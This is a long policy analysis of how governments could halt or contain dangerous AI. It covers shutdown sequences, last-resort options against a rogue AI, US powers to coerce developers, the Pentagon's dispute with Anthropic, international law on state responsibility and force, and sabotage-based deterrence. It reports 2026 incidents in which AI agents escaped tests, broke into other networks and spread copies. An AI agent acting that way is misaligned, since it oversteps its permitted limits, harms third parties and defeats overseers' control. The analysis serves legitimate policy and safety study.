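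Barnett and colleagues describe a different sequence for a world in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor AI chips worldwide and strictly limit the computing power available for training. They might also restrict existing models. They would ban research that lets developers build stronger AI with less computing power, and stop the most capable models from spreading. Unlike Gruetzemacher's plan, which ends with recovery, this one ends with lasting controls because it is meant to halt AI progress, not only to deal with one incident.

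In 2025 RAND published a framework for emergency preparedness by Somani and colleagues. Gruetzemacher says it emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination between them, and finds that the steps in such plans generally fit his own sequence. That emphasis suits the incidents of 2026 better than a series of escalating steps that ends in power cuts. Training and a clear chain of command would probably have helped OpenAI's staff to act on their alarms, and Australian officials to pass on the company's email sooner.

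### Last-resort measures against a rogue AI

In another 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer examined what could stop a rogue AI on a global scale. Gruetzemacher discusses the study's three options: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

One of the two hypothetical AI tools would hunt down the rogue system and delete it. The other, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would multiply across computers and compete with the rogue for resources, though he is unsure it could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so a government might deal with one uncontrolled AI by releasing another. He would use these tools mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off anything the rogue needs.

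Vermeer considers a complete global internet shutdown particularly difficult. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and has no central switch. Individual countries have shut down their own access. Egypt's government cut off nearly all access for about five days in 2011, at a direct cost that the OECD put at $90 million or more. A global shutdown would cost far more and would also cut off the people trying to coordinate a response. It could slow the rogue AI's spread, but a copy inside a data centre with its own power would keep running.

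An electromagnetic pulse would do the most damage to bystanders. A nuclear weapon detonated far above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can disable electronics and power lines over a huge area. In 1962 an American test about 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, and the radiation it left behind damaged satellites. The effect on modern equipment is hard to predict, but shielded data centres running the AI might survive while hospitals, water pumps and telephones failed.

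Gruetzemacher treats the pulse as one possible way to carry out a Class 2 shutdown. It could be worth the damage only if it were likely to work and the alternative were close to the end of human control. None of Vermeer's three options offers much assurance of working.

### What users lose

Shutting down established models would probably be more disruptive than the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Few firms could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The cyber-defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 had more reason to complain.

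Accidental outages give some idea of what a shutdown would disrupt. On 10 June 2025 a routine software update disconnected some of OpenAI's servers from the network. According to OpenAI, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, and availability of the service for developers fell to 75%. Full recovery came 13 hours after the worst period began. Pulsetic (2026) logged "minor" errors in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lasted just under two hours on 3 September 2026. These figures don't measure harm to users. Many people could try again during these outages, but under a government order every request would fail, perhaps for weeks.

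An ordinary software failure in July 2024 gives a better idea of what can happen to hospitals. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. Roughly a fifth of the affected services dealt directly with patients. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Hospitals probably depend less on any one AI model than on Windows, so shutting one down would do less damage today, but the damage would grow as hospitals hand more work to AI.

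A shutdown may hurt small firms more than large ones. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that large companies can afford to use many models, while smaller ones are likely to rely on the same few. An order also stops only the models of companies that obey it, so criminals could keep using a stolen or open model after the people defending against them had lost their best tools.

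These costs are a reason to hesitate before shutting down a public service, but a much weaker reason not to stop research. In July a government could have ordered OpenAI to end its hacking test without interrupting ChatGPT. After the September incident OpenAI itself paused training and other work that gave its most capable models access to tools, and it bore most of the cost of the pause. The Insider reports that it resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

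### Partial shutdowns and fallbacks

A government or developer can often start with a smaller step than a full shutdown, such as suspending one job or a group of accounts, taking away an agent's tools, or moving users back to an older model. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the alarm is to be real.

Let *p* be that probability, *D* the damage a real threat would do, *e* the share of the damage that a measure prevents, and *C* the measure's cost to users. The measure is better than doing nothing if

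*peD* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*eD*)

In a hypothetical case, a real threat would do $10 billion in damage. A full shutdown costs users $500 million and prevents 80% of the damage, while a partial one costs $20 million and prevents 40%. The partial shutdown is worth it if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 0.5%. The full one costs $480 million more and prevents another $4 billion in damage, so it is the better choice only above 12%. An uncertain alarm can therefore justify a quick, narrow restriction at a much lower probability than a full shutdown would require.

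The calculation assumes that officials can move to a full shutdown later without losing anything. That is wrong if the system can spread in the meantime. An agent that has begun to copy itself may justify a full shutdown at a much lower probability.

Officials can also exempt hospitals and defenders from a shutdown. An exemption makes sense when the danger comes from users, since a hospital is unlikely to use a jailbreak to attack anyone. The government did something similar in June when it loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 before letting Fable 5 return. An exemption makes less sense when the model itself is misbehaving, because the hospital's copy could be as dangerous as any other, and the hospital would then need a different model.

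Guccione advises firms to list the tasks that depend on AI and prepare a fallback for the most important ones. ITPro also quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who advises against relying on a single provider. A second provider helps if a government stops one model. If the government stops all frontier models at once, a firm would need an older model, ordinary software or employees who still know how to do the work.

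Gruetzemacher argues that fallbacks also make officials more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown, because they know that society can cope with it. He would start with food, medicines and backup power. A hospital that has practised working without AI for a day is safer in an outage, and it gives ministers one less reason to delay a shutdown in a real emergency.

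## Seizure and coercion of a developer by its own government

A shutdown order works only if the developer can and will obey it. If a company refuses, or has lost control of its system, a government may want its computers, engineers or money, or may want to run the company itself. The US government has several such powers, but Congress wrote them with wars and foreign enemies in mind. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the view of Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, that the June export-control order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it.

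### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The act's definition of that term, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. A president could therefore probably invoke the act after an AI system attacked the power grid, even if no foreign state was involved.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before others, and agencies regularly use it this way, including for software. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls these broader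 powers largely untested. He mentions that two administrations used them to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, whereas the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds no use of the allocation power since the Cold War.

The institute's memo describes two ways to restrict AI under Title I. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order the other companies to prioritize other work over dangerous models. By the same reasoning, it could order a developer to devote its computers to containing an escaped system. The memo calls such uses unprecedented and unlikely.

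Critics of an earlier order on AI objected that the act is about production and cannot be used to impose restrictions. The memo dismisses this objection as legally dubious, and the act's wording on allocation is broad. But an order to do one job first does not forbid a company from doing another, and a developer with enough computers could do both.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, notes that agencies have claimed the power to demand something a company does not already make, although the act does not clearly grant it. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. After a loss of control, officials might want a retrained model or a tool for finding stray copies, and no developer sells either. If a developer refused, officials could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

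The government could not use the Defense Production Act to keep a developer's engineers at work, because Title I exempts employment contracts. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $10,000, though the individuals responsible could spend up to a year in prison. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Most of the rest of the act is also close to lapsing, since Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A few sections have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. One of them protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests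 that developers could use it to agree on a pause. If Congress let the other sections expire, the government would lose the power to compel a developer but could still approve a pause among willing ones.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Goitein (2025) warns in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the government can use such emergency powers to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

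The Treasury could use a freeze to stop a developer from receiving money or paying its cloud hosts. But the July attack on Hugging Face began on an American company's own machines, so it would be hard to call it a foreign threat. Foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank, own part of OpenAI, so the government could argue that foreigners have an interest in OpenAI's property, but it would still need a threat from abroad. The law would fit better if foreign spies had stolen a model. Massey (2025) discusses the law mainly as a way to control foreign access to AI.

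IEEPA also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too, although the argument is weaker for an agent that is breaking into servers. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it ruled that the act did not authorise the president's emergency tariffs.

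Freezing the company's assets might make a loss of control worse. The computers would keep running until somebody switched them off, while the company could no longer pay the people trying to regain control. The Treasury can license particular payments, but it would have to work out quickly which ones were essential.

### Emergency control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president war powers over wire and radio that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls "nebulous". They date back to a 1912 law that let the president close or take over radio stations in a war or disaster. The legal scholar Matthew Conaty, interviewed in GBH's *How a century-old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), has studied how a president might use the section against the media today.

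The president can close or take over wire communication facilities only if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Data centres connect to the internet mostly by fibre-optic cable, which falls under this power, but an accident at an American developer would not normally involve war or the threat of it. His power over radio applies in any national emergency, but it covers only radio stations and devices that could guide an aircraft or missile from more than five miles away, so it does not extend to AI servers.

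Even during a war, a data centre might not count as a communication facility, since it mostly processes data and does not carry other people's messages. The government could more easily order a telecoms company to disconnect the building, but that would isolate the model inside without stopping it. The Institute for Law & AI ranks this section among its less promising options.

### Searches, new managers and takeovers

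Police can search a developer's offices and take its computers if a judge finds probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If an AI agent broke into a network unprompted, however, there may have been no crime. Warrants can sometimes cover computers outside the developer's buildings. In April 2021 the FBI, acting under a warrant, deleted hackers' programs from hundreds of American servers before telling the owners. Officials might use a similar warrant to remove copies of a model that criminals had installed on other people's machines.

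US law already lets regulators replace a bank's management. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators closed it on a Friday and had appointed a new chief executive by Monday. They could do this because Congress had given them the power in advance and they had decades of practice. No agency has that power over AI companies or that experience with them. A court can put an outside monitor in a company, as one did at Volkswagen after its guilty plea in 2017, but that requires a conviction or a settlement.

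An old conscription law still lets the US president take over a plant that refuses an order for goods meant only for the armed forces, but it does not clearly cover an order to contain a dangerous model. A president who seized a developer without statutory authority could expect a claim for compensation and a challenge based on the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against the seizure of steel mills. Full nationalisation would probably need a new act of Congress.

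### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has not used any of these takeover powers against an AI developer. It came closest in a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Nobody alleged that Claude had harmed anyone, so the dispute is evidence of the government's leverage over a developer, but not of how it would respond to a disaster.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. According to Anthropic's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under an agreed usage policy and demanded in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026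 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the broader wording within 180 days.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless Amodei accepted by that Friday. The Pentagon also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that excludes a supplier from government work. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is essential to national defence and the second that it is a danger to it.

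Rozenshtein thought the legal case for using the act depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its product. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. He compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the act.

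Anthropic did not give in, and the government chose to exclude the company. Trump and Hegseth announced the decision on social media on 27 February, and Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the courts reached opposite results because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently. One definition requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, held that this definition did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract, and set aside the designation made under that statute. She also found that the government had retaliated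 against Anthropic for its speech.

The other statute covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

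Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

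The dispute suggests the government's quickest leverage comes from its role as a customer. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic within days and defend the decision in court afterwards. Threats can also work. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win a lawsuit if the threat changed behaviour, and other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argues that blacklisting one company shows the others what the government is willing to do.

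But the dispute also shows the limits of this leverage. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and its other customers, and the ruling did not bar its products from the whole federal government. If Claude had been attacking other people's networks, removing it from the Pentagon would not have stopped the attacks, and the government would have lost some access to the developer just when it needed information. The appeals court's reading may still matter after an incident, because if motive is irrelevant, an agency might not have to show bad faith to exclude a developer whose training had accidentally made a model unreliable.

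### Whether a government should take over after a disaster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for public control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect its models from foreign spies, and that its chief executive should not command something so powerful. He preferred the government's chain of command and constitutional checks, though he thought the result might look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation.

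A disaster would strengthen this argument. Officials running a developer could halt a test without waiting for the company to report a problem, and they would answer to elected politicians. However, government ownership would not have fixed what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's staff did not understand the alarms. A government that owned the developer would also be investigating itself after the next accident, and victims might find it harder to sue, since states can often claim immunity.

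After the attacks of September 2001, the United States took over airport screening from private companies and staffed it with federal employees. In 2015, undercover inspectors got banned items past the federal screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Private screeners might have done no better, but government control evidently did not guarantee competent screening.

The main argument against a takeover is that it could make whoever is in control too powerful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar et al., 2024), from the research group Forethought, gives this as its main reason not to merge the leading projects into one. Rival companies can check one another, and a government can regulate them from outside. There is also reason to doubt that emergency control would stay narrow. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have turned a law for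 wartime production into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October, Trump invoked the act to support oil production (*Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, The Straits Times).

A government that seized a developer's buildings and model weights could also lose the people who understand the system, because it can't easily make researchers stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. When the United States took over the telephone network for a year in 1918, it dealt with this problem by leaving the companies' own managers in place. Keeping the managers would be less attractive after an AI disaster if they had caused it.

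Governments have options between regulating a developer and owning it. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), expect the US government to increase its control in steps, as national security seems to require. A government could temporarily take over only the dangerous system, with a fixed end date and the engineers still at work. This would meet much of the need for containment while giving officials less lasting power than ownership would. Congress would have to pass a law for this before the emergency, similar to the law on failed banks.

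### China's wider powers

The Chinese state has less need for new laws. Its Emergency Response Law lets governments requisition the property of companies and individuals, but they must pay compensation and return the property afterwards. Under its Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area. American law has rough equivalents of both, but Chinese officials face much less risk that a court will stop them.

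China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for. It sorts emergencies into four levels. Counties lead the first response to the mildest emergencies, and provinces lead it for the two most serious levels, under central direction if necessary. This puts an official in charge of every incident, which the US does not do. The plan suits floods better than AI agents, though, because an agent may be running in several provinces at once and nobody may know at first how serious the incident is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Considerations for Frontier AI Governance in China* finds that China has a substantial regulatory framework to build on, but proposes changes in areas including emergency response.

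Chinese regulators have used their powers on AI providers, mostly over content. A district office of the internet regulator in Chongqing found that a writing service called Kaishanhou had generated banned material. The office issued a warning and suspended the writing function for 15 days under China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The case was small, but the rules let the regulator stop one function of a running service without first proving a crime.

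The Chinese state can be much harsher with large companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. The state can also gain influence inside a company without nationalising it. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its directors.

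These powers make a company more likely to obey an order, but they don't give the company the technical means to stop a system. Using them can also hurt the economy. The crackdown that included Didi frightened investors, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading technology entrepreneurs to reassure them of the state's support. Beijing wants strong AI companies for many of the same reasons as Washington, so it too may hesitate to cripple one. Several of China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of their models, so the state can't reach copies abroad no matter how much control it has over the company.

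## Force and responsibility across borders

No government, even China's, has authority over a developer's staff and computers in another country. When an agent built in one country damages a government system in another, the injured government can ban the developer's products or sue it, but any further action involves the state where the developer is based. International law determines whether that state is responsible for the harm and what the injured government may do in response.

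Suppose an agent being tested by an American company escapes from the test, breaks into another country's tax authority and erases a year of records. This would resemble the Medicare breach, but with serious damage.

### Whether a developer's act is the state's act

States are seldom legally responsible for what private companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. International courts treat most of them as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. A developer's act could count as the state's under Article 4, 5, 8 or 11.

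Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, but not private developers. If a defence ministry ran the agent itself, the state would be responsible. It could hardly argue that the agent had disobeyed, because a state is responsible even for officials who exceed their orders. Article 5 covers companies that the law authorises to use public powers, such as a firm that guards prisoners. It does not cover a company testing a product, because that is not a public power.

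Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, set a strict test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped select their targets, but the court held that it was not responsible for their abuses without "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. In 2026 the US government influenced OpenAI mainly through voluntary agreements and a request to delay a release, far less involvement than it had with the contras.

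Article 11 covers acts that a state later adopts as its own. When students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, so the ICJ held Iran responsible. For the article to apply to the United States, the US government would have to do something comparable, such as defending the attack on the tax authority and refusing to let anyone stop it.

A state is more likely to be responsible if it hires a developer to carry out attacks. An article in the online law journal Just Security discusses AI cyber operations by or on behalf of the US government. It warns that rogue agents with orders to attack real targets could cause an escalation that ends in direct military confrontation. According to the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will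 carry them out unlawfully. But if the state effectively controls the operation, it is responsible even if its instructions are ignored. If an agent strayed from a criminal's server to a foreign hospital's, the state's responsibility would depend largely on how closely officials had been supervising the agent.

A state can also be at fault before anyone uses the system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state may be responsible if it develops or buys military AI without ensuring that the system complies with international law.

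Taking over a developer would also increase a government's legal exposure. Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's acts, but if officials ran the developer's tests, their state would probably be responsible for what the AI agents did abroad.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm by others. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible. The court found that Albania had watched the channel closely and must have known about the mines, yet had warned nobody. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

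To rely on this rule, the country with the erased tax records would have to show that the US government knew of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps within its power. In the Medicare case, no public evidence suggests that American officials knew of the breach before OpenAI reported it to Australia. They have known since July that agents can escape from tests, but this general knowledge is much weaker than Albania's, which the court inferred from Albania's watch over one narrow channel.

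Mandatory incident reports would make it harder for a government to claim it didn't know about a danger. If a developer had reported the same flaw to U.S. officials three times and they had done nothing, a country harmed by that flaw would have a much better case against the United States. Governments might therefore have a legal reason not to ask for reports, although many lawyers think a state is also responsible for what it should have known.

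The injured country would also have to show that the American failure caused its loss. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, meaning the harm would not have happened without the failure, from legal causation, meaning the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Repeated reports of the same flaw would make the harm easier to foresee, but the connection would be harder to establish if the agent had escaped by a route nobody had seen before.

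Governments disagree about whether the duty to prevent harm binds them in cyberspace. France accepts it as law, while a 2015 report by UN experts lists it among voluntary norms. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, includes the duty among the rules relevant to cyber proxies, such as hackers who work for a state without belonging to it. It also finds that international law has important limits in restraining or punishing these proxies.

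### Protest, reparation and countermeasures

A government can always protest, expel diplomats or ban a company's products, because these acts may be unfriendly but don't break international law. It can demand reparation from another state only if that state has broken international law. Erasing a country's tax records would probably be a breach if the act counted as the other state's. Creating a small test file on a statistics server is less clearly a breach, because governments disagree about whether a minor intrusion violates sovereignty.

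A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the harm, by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. Compensation can be slow to collect. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay the United Kingdom about £844,000 in 1949, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The court also needs both sides' consent to hear a case, and the United States withdrew its general consent during its dispute with Nicaragua.

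An injured state can also take countermeasures to make the responsible state comply with international law. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The injured state must first ask the other state to stop, unless the matter is urgent. Countermeasures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they must not involve force. A government that takes them against the wrong state has itself broken the law. If the application that agents hijacked to attack Hugging Face had been in a third country, a hasty government might have made this mistake.

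| Response | What the injured state must show | Whether Australia could have used it over Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or other unfriendly but lawful acts | Nothing | Yes |
| Demand for reparation | A breach for which the US is responsible | Doubtful |
| Countermeasures | The same, and usually a prior request to stop | Doubtful |
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack, and a necessary and proportionate response | No |

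If the agent is still running on foreign servers and no state is at fault, the injured government cannot use countermeasures, but it might plead necessity under the commission's Article 25. It would have to show that deleting the agent remotely was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that the deletion did not seriously harm the other country's essential interests. Courts rarely accept this plea. In the Corfu case, after mines killed British sailors, Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The ICJ still held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty.

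### When force would be lawful

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Many governments accept that a cyberattack could qualify if it did as much damage as bombs, for example by making a dam burst, but erasing tax records probably would not.

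Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The classic statement of necessity comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a private American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into the United States and burned the ship. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government could hardly meet that standard if it could stop the agent by phoning the developer.

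The *Caroline* affair also raised the problem of attacks by private groups based in another country. The United States, Australia and some other governments hold that a victim state may strike such a group if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop it, and both countries used this doctrine to justify strikes in Syria. Mexico, Brazil and others object because the doctrine lets the state carrying out the strike decide that another government has failed. Supporters reply that otherwise a victim state would have to endure attacks by groups based in any country with a weak or hostile government.

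The doctrine would be even harder to apply to an escaped AI agent, because it was developed for armed groups that intend to attack, and the developer in the example meant no harm. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping, the ICJ gave some weight to whether the attacker had aimed at the United States specifically. An agent that accidentally gained access to a dam's controls during a test might not count as having aimed at a particular country. But the people downstream would be in the same danger whatever the agent's reasons, so a court might put more weight on the effects if the attack was still going on.

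The 2026 incidents fall far short of justifying force on any of these views. They killed nobody and destroyed little, and most had ended before the authorities knew about them. Australia could not have claimed that the United States was unable to act, because it was able to deal with the developers. The United States could not have treated the Hugging Face attack as an attack by a foreign state, since OpenAI is American.

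### Strikes to enforce a treaty

Some people who expect advanced AI to threaten human survival want governments to be ready to use force before any attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide end to large training runs, with limits on computing power that would also bind governments and armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He considered the risk of a nuclear exchange acceptable if it was necessary to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he meant action by states under an agreed rule, not violence by individuals.

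More detailed plans followed. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a treaty that would prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for two decades and require licences for developers above certain levels of computing power. MIRI researchers published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of chip clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s. A draft treaty that accompanied the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would also let members act against countries outside the treaty, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes.

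Countries can agree by treaty to inspections and penalties, but the treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it. A strike on such a country would therefore need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence. The United States and China could each veto a strike, so the Council could approve one only against a country that neither wants to protect. A claim of self-defence would be weak, because building a data centre is not an armed attack.

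In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, saying it would be used to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq then expanded its weapons programme in secret. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that preventing human extinction matters more than obeying any law. That argument is only as strong as the evidence that a particular data centre would cause extinction, and governments don't agree on that evidence.

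### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reasoned that if one great power came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, each government would hold back. They thought this situation already largely existed, but that governments had to maintain it.

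The threats would escalate in steps:

- Spies learn how far the rival's project has progressed.
- Insiders or hackers covertly damage it, for example by tampering with training data or slowing a training run.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.

At the extreme, a government might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

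According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the plan requires both sides to communicate and verify each other's activities, develop effective means of sabotage, build data centres in rural areas so that an attack would spare civilians, and watch each other closely. Barnett and colleagues add that the plan includes measures such as chip export controls and protection of model weights to guard against terrorists and other rogue actors.

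Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, gives some support to the covert steps. It wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges and slowed Iran's enrichment programme without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium, and the worm spread to computers outside Iran. Sabotage may therefore delay a project without ending it, which could be enough if the two sides used the delay to negotiate.

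### Objections to the threat of sabotage

Deterrence requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but MAIM has no equally clear line. AI systems improve gradually, so a government may not know which training run its rival will consider intolerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a red line must be possible for outsiders to monitor, clearly announced by governments, and related to the danger. A limit on computing power meets the first two conditions better than the third, because improved methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

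*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, gives the usual reply that people would come to accept new red lines, arguing that norms adapt to strategic reality and that nuclear deterrence would once have sounded absurd too. People may adapt, but the United States and the Soviet Union went through several dangerous crises while learning what the other would tolerate. A treaty such as Yudkowsky's would set a common limit in advance, though it would require the cooperation that MAIM tries to do without.

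A government also has to track its rival's progress, and AI Frontiers objects that chips, data centres and computing power are poor signals of it. A rival could improve its methods without building anything new, or spread training over several sites. Inspections might help, but a government that suspected a secret project would have to find it among many ordinary data centres.

Suppose there are 500 large data centres, of which five are secretly training a forbidden model. If intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of the secret projects and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent sites, they will list about 4.5 real projects and 10 innocent sites, so fewer than a third of the listed sites will be real targets. These numbers are invented, but false alarms can outnumber correct ones when secret projects are rare, even if the agencies seldom make mistakes. A government could investigate each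 suspicion before acting, unless it believed it had only days left.

Attackers could instead target chip factories, which are fewer and harder to hide. Barnett and colleagues mention that one country might unilaterally halt chip production as a last resort, and that this prospect could push its rivals to cooperate. But the most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, where an attack could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

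Misattribution is also a danger at the covert stage. A failed training run might be sabotage or an ordinary fault, and an escaped agent could look like a state's cyberattack. The players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise struggled with that uncertainty. Supporters of MAIM can correctly reply that the attacker does not need to find out who caused an earlier incident, because MAIM's threats are aimed at a known project, but the victim still has to decide who damaged its project and whether worse is coming.

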